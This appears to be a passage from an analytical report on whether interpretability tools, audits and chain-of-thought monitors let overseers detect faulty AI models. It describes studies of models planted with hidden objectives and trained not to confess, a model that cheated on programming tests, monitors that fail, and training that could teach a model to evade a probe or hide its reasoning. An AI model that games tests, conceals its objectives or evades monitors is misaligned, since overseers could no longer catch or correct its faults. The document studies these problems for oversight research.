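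The harder test used images without the tag, as someone unaware of it might. With three of the methods, heatmaps from the faulty and sound networks had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, so the shortcut had changed the heatmaps. But an engineer could notice this only by comparing them with heatmaps from a sound network, and a heatmap of an untagged X-ray can't show that the problem is a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation methods may work even when the shortcut is unknown.

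Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
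| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but only the group with both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, so they are little help if the user hasn't thought of the right one. Some of the hesitation was indiscriminate, since unwarned people who saw influential training images also gave the sound classifier a 3.

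This evidence about image networks is old and covers only three families of methods. The methods could often confirm a visible shortcut when users already suspected a specific one, but they were a poor way to discover a problem that nobody suspected.

### How much of a model a circuit covers

Circuit researchers have a stricter test of what an explanation leaves out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small works out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers traced this answer to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are parts of the network that move information between words.

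To test the circuit, they replaced every other head's activity with its average value, which removed the information those heads carried about the names. They measured performance as $F$, the average gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. The whole model scored 3.56, and the circuit alone achieved 87% of that, which is good evidence of faithfulness.

But when they disabled the heads that copy the right name into the answer, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads that are normally inactive had taken over. An engineer who had found and removed the first group would have been surprised to see the behaviour continue. A smaller circuit that left out these backup heads was also faithful, scoring within 0.1 of the whole model, so the faithfulness test did not reveal the omission.

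Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness. Let $M$ be the model and $C$ the circuit. For every group of parts $K$ within the circuit, removing $K$ should affect both equally, so that

$$\bigl|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\bigr|$$

is small. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them to work. A researcher who has found the first can remove all of it. Nothing is left of the explanation, but the model still answers correctly, and the large difference exposes the omission.

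Twenty-six heads form about 67 million groups, too many to test them all. Groups chosen at random or by the heads' function gave only small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. A search for bad cases then found groups with differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. An overseer who saw only the first two sets of tests would have got the wrong impression, even though the researchers would have reported every result honestly.

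*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why standard methods miss backups. Most of them start from a normal run of the model, corrupt one part at a time, and keep the parts whose corruption changes the output. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, corrupting one changes nothing, so the method keeps neither. The opposite procedure starts from a corrupted run and restores one part at a time. It finds both backups but misses parts that work only together, because restoring one of them doesn't change the output. Running both procedures finds the parts that each would miss alone. The usual preference for small circuits makes backups even easier to miss, since the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one of any set of backups.

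The gaps are wider in larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, they estimate that they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They traced a substitute model built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and whatever the substitute fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also does not explain why the model attends to some words and not others.

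Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that particular mechanisms exist, and check them by suppressing features in the original model. An engineer can use these results, but they give an overseer no basis for saying that a mechanism is absent, since the method might have failed on the prompts where the model uses that mechanism.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure detection rates more directly by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a language model that had a hidden objective. According to Lindsey and colleagues, fictional documents taught the model about biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and penalised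 it for mentioning them. It then also exploited biases it had only read about, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective. This shows that people can find such an objective, but four teams are too few to establish a detection rate, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 19% to 99%. If an overseer initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, an audit that finds nothing would lower it to 8.2% at the low end of that range and to less than 0.1% at the high end.

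Finding the objective would not have explained everything the model did. Lindsey and colleagues, who already knew the objective, later found features for reward model biases that were active in all sorts of conversations. Suppressing these features cut the chance that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from other pathways. The model had apparently learned a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up.

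Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with one extra tool at a time, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

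Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another language model to write varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, which can bring out information that the target hides in conversation. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the same tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

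Success depended at least as much on the model being examined as on the tool. Averaged over all tools, it ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Useful clues did not always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never found the cheating.

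These percentages can't go straight into the Bayes calculation because the benchmark doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, and the agent had to make ten guesses each time, so it could never report that a model was sound. An engineer could follow up on ten guesses, but an overseer would get ten guesses even about a sound model.

A second benchmark, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), tests how much of a hidden rule an auditor can recover. It uses 720 small language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by secret rules based on one to four of ten facts. An AI agent saw ten decisions, usually with the output of one interpretability tool, and then predicted others. For models that gave no explanation of their own, the agent predicted 75.0% correctly without a tool and 79.7% with the best one, which traces how much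 each fact influenced the decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve its predictions.

Coverage fell quickly as the rules grew. With the best tool, the agent predicted 96.6% of decisions when the rule used one fact and 60.8% when it used four, which is not far above guessing. The tool still helped the agent identify some of the right facts. That could be enough to start debugging, but an auditor who knows two of the four facts can't say how the model will treat the next case.

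Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind leaves readable traces, which would make the behaviours in their models too easy to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training that installs a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 such models, one tool recovered the behaviour better from those that had kept more of their general knowledge, so planted behaviours may be harder to find with at least that tool. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

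The tools and agents are also changing. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that current tools for reading a model's internals still don't clearly help auditing agents. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out hidden behaviours by briefly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of examples. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but nobody has yet compared the method with other auditing tools.

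### An audit that included sound models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, included models with no planted flaws. They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added an abrupt jump in risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only the models' predictions for invented patients it submitted.

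It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%). But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without planted flaws. Most of the problems it reported across the study were things the models really did, though often minor ones. An overseer who waited for a report with no problems would rarely approve a model.

She could do better by looking only at the first problem on each list and counting it only if a program confirms it on the model. This rule would have caught the planted flaw in 68 of 72 runs and raised an alarm in 6 of the 24 runs on the other models. If 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, about 94 of those and 225 of the sound ones would trigger an alarm, so an alarm would mean roughly a 30% chance of a serious flaw. About 681 models would pass, and fewer than six of them, or 0.8%, would be flawed.

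That is much stronger than the results on the language model benchmarks, but the task was more limited. The models had 25 named inputs, the flaws were large, and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to report. GPT-6 Astra missed one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A script written to find these kinds of flaw caught all 24.

### When partial coverage is enough

One could reply that a justification rarely has to cover everything. When a lender refuses credit, its adverse action notice needs to give only the principal reasons, and the applicant doesn't need to know every way the lender's model might fail with other people.

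This is right about the length of the notice, but the lender has to examine more factors than it discloses. When it calls two reasons "principal", it claims that no omitted factor mattered more. If its model has thirty listed inputs, the lender can check this by applying the same measure to each one. Which measure to use is still an open question, as the Wells Fargo example showed, but the lender can compare every input. If a language model reads the application as free text, nobody has a full list of what might have influenced the model, so the claim is much harder to support.

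Partial coverage is enough when the claim is narrow and someone can list the cases it covers. A developer can show that a model never uses an applicant's postcode by removing postcodes from its inputs, without understanding anything else about the model. An auditor can test whether any of a fixed list of patient groups gets predictions that are too low. Neither result shows that the model is fair or safe in general. A safety report that lists the worrying features a tool found doesn't show this either, because it can't include the features the tool missed.

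### Whether the checks fail together

The other half of the reply is that a safety argument for a broad claim need not depend on one tool. A developer can combine several imperfect checks, and a fault has to get past all of them. If three checks each catch 60% of faults and fail independently, a fault escapes all three only 6.4% of the time. Three clean results then reduce the overseer's estimated probability of a fault from 10% to 0.7%, close to the result of a single check that catches 95% of faults.

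If the three checks always miss the same faults, the second and third add nothing and the risk stays at 4.3%. The true risk is probably between this and what it would be if the checks failed independently. Suppose all three checks miss the same tenth of faults, while each still catches 60% overall and they fail independently on the rest. Three clean results then leave a 1.5% risk, and adding more checks that miss the same tenth cannot bring it below 1.1%.

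Repeating one check is a poor substitute for adding a different one. Liu and Yang ran GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 24 flawed models. It found the flaw in all three runs on 23 models and missed it in all three on the other. If runs with the same miss rate had failed independently, all three would have missed the flaw in only about 1 in 14,000 models. The script caught the flaw that all three runs missed, so a different kind of check did help, although the script was written for those flaws.

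*AuditBench* found that auditing tools sometimes miss different faults and sometimes fail together. One tool gave the agent summaries of long test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program. In 41 of 64 runs, the agent used these summaries to identify a model's tendency to defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs using ordinary chat. But the agent found another model's hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, down from 60 with chat, apparently because it followed Petri's leads and explored less on its own. The two approaches therefore miss different faults, but a developer would have to run them separately to benefit. On the hardest group of models, nearly every tool did badly. Whatever made those models hard to audit affected the tools together, so a safety argument that multiplied their miss rates would be too optimistic.

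An overseer can ask for better evidence than a separate detection rate for each check. The developer can run all the checks on the same planted faults and count how many faults every check misses. That count reflects any blind spots the checks share, at least for the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues publish results for each tool on each model, so others could look for behaviours that every tool tends to miss.

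## What people and automated monitors do with an explanation

A check that detects a fault is useless if the person who reads the result approves the model anyway. The reader may also be an automated monitor, a second model that examines the first one's outputs or reasoning for signs of a particular behaviour. Both people and monitors can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate information, and the information often changes before it reaches them.

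### Four levels of access

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels at which someone might examine a model, starting with the one closest to its computation.

| Level | What the reader gets | What may have changed since the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | Numbers from the model's layers, usually read with probes or similar tools | Nothing, though few people can read it |
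| Raw reasoning | The text the model writes before its answer | Factors that drove the answer may be missing or misrepresented |
| Processed reasoning | A provider's summary or filtered version of that text | Doubts and self-corrections may be gone, and the reasoning may look more coherent than it was |
| User-facing explanation | The account in an interface, report or letter | Clarity, company policy or persuasion may have taken priority over accuracy |

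Suppose a language model assesses loan applications, and an applicant's postcode makes it more likely to refuse her. Its raw reasoning never mentions the postcode. The reasoning describes her debt as high, includes a doubt about this because she is paying it off quickly, and ends in a refusal. The provider's summary mentions the debt but leaves out the doubt, and the letter she receives gives "level of debt" as the reason. Each version resembles the one before it, and nobody has to lie, but the applicant never learns about the postcode or the doubt, either of which might have given her grounds for an appeal.

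These changes are meant to make the explanation easier to understand. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a full account of a network's calculations is still an explanation however complicated it is, and that interpreting it means producing another explanation that people can understand more easily. The applicant could do nothing with a list of ten million numbers, so she needs an interpretation. But she then depends on whoever produced it and can't see the explanation they started from.

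Researchers often treat evidence that reasoning text is faithful as evidence that a monitor can use it to catch bad behaviour. They also infer faithfulness from evidence that a monitor can use the text. Li and colleagues challenged each inference with a case study, using the internal activity and raw reasoning of open-weight models.

### A jury that already had the answer

DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model, analysed 200 pieces of code for security vulnerabilities, their type and whether an attacker could exploit them. Li and colleagues then trained probes on the model's internal activity to detect whether its text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed exploitability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

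This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it sounds. The model was rereading its own text when it was probed, and classifiers that used only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its verdict. In addition, for 170 of the 200 outputs, that text was the explanation that followed the raw reasoning, not the reasoning itself.

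Li and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They held the model's activity at its average level along the direction for "identifies a vulnerability" while the model analysed 59 pieces of code. This changed 15 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The intervention also removed the identification step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. The direction therefore seems to have some influence on what the model writes and concludes, although Li and colleagues accept that it may not control that step alone.

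They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) to grade 59 of DeepSeek-14B's analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority grade matched the human label in 25 cases (42%), while grading every analysis as correct would have matched 31 (53%). The jury also did worse than this baseline on analyses by two larger models.

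In one analysis, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow it. In the C programming language, a null character marks the end of a text, and the functions that measure and copy it all stop at the same one, so the overflow can't happen that way. All three jurors accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

This mistake is striking but not typical. Human reviewers found 16 of the 59 analyses incorrect. The jury graded only one of these, the null-character analysis, as fully correct, and 11 others as partially correct. It also graded 8 of the 31 correct analyses as incorrect, so accepting plausible stories too easily can't be its only problem. When Li and colleagues counted only whether the jury separated correct analyses from all others, it was right 66% of the time, above the baseline but not significantly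 so.

The test cases also deliberately include a high share of monitor errors, so 42% is not an estimate of how the jury would do on ordinary code. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors. Still, the jury had enough material to do better. A security expert with the same material agreed moderately with the first human reviewer (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15.

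More faithful reasoning would not have helped this jury. The claim about null characters is false whether or not the model relied on it, and the jurors had enough information to see that. An overseer who blamed the explanation would try to improve the reasoning text, even though a better reader or a test of the code would have caught the error.

### A monitor that needed only the answer

In their other case study, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a note saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. The model chose the professor's option 112 times. In 48 of these cases, it had answered correctly without the note. For example, it connected a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem with pilgrimages, but switched to "the reconstruction of trade routes" when the note said the professor favoured that answer.

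The monitor, GPT-5.4, read the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the answer key, and correctly separated 11 swayed answers from 11 unswayed ones. With only 22 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 85% to 100%. But every swayed answer was the professor's option and every unswayed answer was correct, so a rule based only on the final answer also scored 22 out of 22. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the reasoning text helped the monitor.

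The reasoning text might matter more to a monitor without an answer key, as is usual when someone oversees a model on open questions. About 73% of the reasoning texts that Li and colleagues examined mentioned the professor. Li and colleagues did not test whether a monitor without the key could use those mentions to detect swayed answers.

They also looked for the place inside the model where the note had its effect. To do this, they copied internal activity from the run without the note into the run with it, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. If $m$ is the correct option's lead over the professor's option, the recovery is

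$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

Suppose the lead is 4 without the note, −2 with it, and 1 after copying. Then $R=3/6$, so the copied activity restored half of the lost lead. A site that carries the professor's influence should show more recovery in swayed cases than in similar unswayed ones.

Seven analyses failed to isolate such a site. A search across layers and positions found one promising signal, which disappeared in follow-up tests. Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that a compact mechanism exists and that the reasoning is faithful. The influence may be spread across the network, or their methods may be too weak to find a compact mechanism. On this evidence, a university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like these, but could not tell students that the reasoning text shows how the model reached its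 answers.

### Data scientists and doctors

People have made similar mistakes with much simpler explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income from census data. The researchers had built in six common problems and gave participants charts, either from SHAP or from a readable model that plots each feature's effect. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of suspicion or confusion counted.

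For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The charts accurately showed a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant said "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem, but the group still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

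Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment. Some participants relied on their general experience with machine learning or on the tools' popularity. The people in this study had the technical background to question a chart, which most overseers lack.

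A 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect doctors from a biased model. As Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, with help from a model that estimated the likelihood of three diseases. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

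Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps' apparent benefit of 2.3 points with biased models could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2.

When a model relied on age, the heatmaps revealed the fault by highlighting low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. This would have been useful to an engineer looking for a shortcut, but a clinician diagnosing a patient had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, realise what this implied about the model and then discount its advice.

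Explanations of this kind may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with and without a model's help. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

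### Readers of a model's reasoning

Language models explain themselves in sentences, which look much easier to judge than heatmaps. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can follow the raw reasoning. The researchers removed single sentences from two models' solutions to primary-school maths problems and recorded whether the meaning of a later sentence changed. They then gave 80 university graduates 50 questions each. Each question asked which of four earlier sentences had changed a later one when it was removed.

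Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither spending longer on a question nor having a technical background helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Reviewers who agree about what a model's reasoning depended on may therefore all be wrong.

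The test is harsh, though. In one question, the right choice was the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next step differently but may well have reached the same answer. A reader can miss many such dependencies and still correctly identify the fact or calculation that decided the result.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants with a high-school education each judged the model's answers to eight hard science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam. The model had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw the answers with a different kind of explanation.

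| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that raw reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgment. People who saw raw reasoning accepted almost 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and they were as accurate overall as people who saw both sides (60.4%). People who saw two-sided arguments accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could be due to chance.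 Every group accepted close to half of the wrong answers or more.

Participants found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for raw reasoning, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards to defend that answer. When participants found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted far fewer and judged 66.7% correctly. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning contained flaws.

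### A warning that described no real model

Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments, including a recent one on parole. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole based on profiles adapted from US criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Participants showed significantly less ethnic bias and less sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone. The chart's benefit was marginal compared with the recommendations alone, which the researchers had balanced to avoid introducing bias.

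Daish and colleagues generated the bias figures in the charts at random, so the charts did not describe any real model. These completely unfaithful explanations still seem to have made decisions fairer, perhaps by reminding people to watch for bias. This is a reason to warn decision-makers about bias, but it also means that better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Work on auditors leaves a similar gap. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 people, most of them new to this kind of testing, searching for a model's failures with and without AI assistants. The assistants suggested tests, pointed out failures and drafted reports, so the comparison doesn't establish whether explanations of the model would have improved the auditors' verdicts. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) did ask people, in a small study, to judge from explanations whether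 a hate-speech detector relied on racial bias. The results suggested that people may read such explanations differently from an automated scoring method. These volunteers are imperfect substitutes for parole officers and bank examiners, who have more training and more at stake.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the model's answer. This would help explain the mixed results. A reader can check a model's answer about a contract against the clause it cites, but a heatmap of an X-ray offers no comparable way to confirm that a patient has pneumonia.

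*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) adds that people weigh the cost of checking. Suppose a reader checks an answer only when the cost $c$ is less than the expected loss from trusting it:

$$c<qL$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the answer is wrong and $L$ is the loss if it is. If one answer in ten is wrong and a mistake wastes an hour, checking is worth up to six minutes. An explanation that cuts the check from 20 minutes to 15 still leaves it too long to be worthwhile, but one that cuts it to three minutes makes it worthwhile. According to the same paper, earlier experiments found no benefit because they used tasks where checking took about as much effort with the explanation as without it.

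In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Participants could accept each verdict or ask for more research, and they could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

Participants accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a much wider gap than in any group Palod and colleagues tested. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the result fits the idea that access to evidence helps. The type of explanation made no significant difference to which verdicts participants accepted. They reported using the evidence more than any other source.

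Participants who had a written explanation checked less. Among those without one, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. This did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because Warren and colleagues had selected relevant documents and edited the explanations. A lender defending its refusal of a loan would choose its own documents, and a fluent summary could discourage the applicant from opening them. Some participants also treated statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable, although they did not know who had written it.

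Fok and Weld's rule is slightly too strict, since the parole charts helped people who could not use them to verify anything. But it does explain why engineers, who can rerun the model, find doubtful explanations so useful. A reader who can't rerun the model needs an explanation that contains something she can check.

### What a lay reader can check

The refused loan applicant can check very little. European law entitles her to an intelligible explanation, but she may understand "your debt was too high" and still be unable to tell whether it is true. The letter would be more useful if it gave the amount of debt on record and its source, because she could compare that amount with her own statements in a few minutes. The small benefit from two-sided arguments suggests that the lender might also list what counted in her favour, though it has little reason to make her case well.

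She couldn't learn from any of this whether the debt affected the model's decision. She needs someone who can rerun the model to check that, and she has more reason to believe an independent examiner than the lender.

Regulators also shouldn't judge a form of notice by asking applicants whether they found it helpful, because people gave high ratings to another model's arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones. Regulators could instead show people notices from both sound and faulty refusals, and count how many of the faulty refusals people challenge.

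## What happens when explanations are used in training

People's ratings are a poor test of a refusal notice, and they would become a worse one if a lender used them to train the model that writes its notices. The model would learn to write notices that applicants like, whether or not those notices help anyone spot a faulty refusal. Similarly, when developers train a model using an explanation of that model, the training may improve the model's behaviour or only the explanation.

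Developers use explanations in training in three ways: to choose the training data, to steer the model's internal activity while it learns, and to calculate the reward, the score the model is trained to increase.

### Choosing the training data

Robots can learn a task by imitating recorded demonstrations, but some demonstrations teach them bad habits. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, used influence functions to find the harmful ones. They let a trained robot attempt the task, scored each attempt 1 for success or −1 for failure, and estimated the influence of each demonstration $\xi$. With attempts of equal length, and leaving out a constant, the estimate is

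$$\hat\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R(\tau_i)\,a(\tau_i,\xi)$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts, $R(\tau_i)$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $a(\tau_i,\xi)$ is how much the demonstration $\xi$ encouraged the robot's actions in that attempt. Suppose a demonstration has an effect of 2 on the actions in a successful attempt and 5 on those in a failed one. Its influence is (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5, which makes it a candidate for removal.

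In one experiment, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different movement if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement occurred more often with a particular background colour. When the background was white, the robot often made the wrong movement and the upper book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts, and in 84% after Agia and colleagues used influence scores to choose its demonstrations.

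The result that Orgad and colleagues cite, state-of-the-art performance with 33% of the data, comes from a single simulated task. It also required a variant of the method that also scores the quality of each demonstration. That variant barely improved performance on the bookshelf task, and on another simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. A developer therefore can't assume that influence scores will improve a model.

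This use is unlikely to distort the explanation, because training doesn't reward the robot for having better influence scores. But the scores describe the robot before retraining, so a developer who wants to tell an overseer what shaped the new robot has to calculate them again.

### Steering the model while it learns

Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, let developers intervene more directly. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a developer first writes a description of a trait, such as flattery. An automated process then records the model's internal activity when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector is the average activity with the trait minus the average without it. Subtracting this vector from a finished model's activity suppresses the trait.

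During further training, developers can do the opposite and add the vector. Suppose some training examples contain flattery, and reproducing them requires a value of 3 along the model's flattery direction. If the value starts at 0, training will normally change the model until the value reaches 3. If developers add the 3 themselves, the model can fit the examples without changing in that direction. When they stop adding it after training, the value returns to 0.

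Real training is more complicated than this, and the method's success depends on how well the persona vector captures the trait. Developers can also use persona vectors to monitor a model for unwanted traits such as flattery. If they use the same vector for training and monitoring, a low reading after training could mean that the model didn't learn to flatter, or that it learned to flatter in a way the vector doesn't capture.

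### Rewarding the explanation

The most direct method is to include the explanation in the reward:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\lambda E$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the model does its task, $E$ is a score for the explanation, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. Suppose a lender trains a model to predict who will repay, and uses a probe to detect whether the model is relying on postcodes. $R_{\text{task}}$ is the model's accuracy, and $E$ is higher when the probe finds less sign of postcodes. With invented numbers and $\lambda=0.1$, the model could end up in either of these states:

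| Model | Accuracy | Explanation score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| No longer uses postcodes | 0.86 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Uses postcodes, but the probe misses it | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Both changes increase the reward, but the one that changes only the probe's result increases it more, because the model still uses postcodes and keeps the accuracy they provide. A larger $\lambda$ would not help, because the two explanation scores are equal and the gap in reward is 0.04 at any $\lambda$.

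A better probe would help. If it still detected some sign of postcodes in the last model and gave that model an explanation score of 0.6, the honest change would score higher whenever $\lambda$ was above 0.04/0.3, or about 0.13. The outcome also depends on which change training finds first, which the formula doesn't include. Reasoning text has the same problem, since penalising visible bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

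Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire got useful results from this kind of reward in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained Google's language model Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false statements. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web to label statements as true or false and to grade attempted corrections. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's internal activity. One set of probes flagged doubtful statements. Gemma kept, retracted or corrected each one, and a separate set of probes supplied the reward for its retractions and corrections. Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

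The complete system produced 58% fewer false statements than the original Gemma. This figure includes the effects of the flagging probes, which keep running after training, and of a step that picks the best of 32 proposed corrections. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false statements unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Adding the same flagging and inserted corrections to the original Gemma, without the training, already reduced false statements by around 31%.

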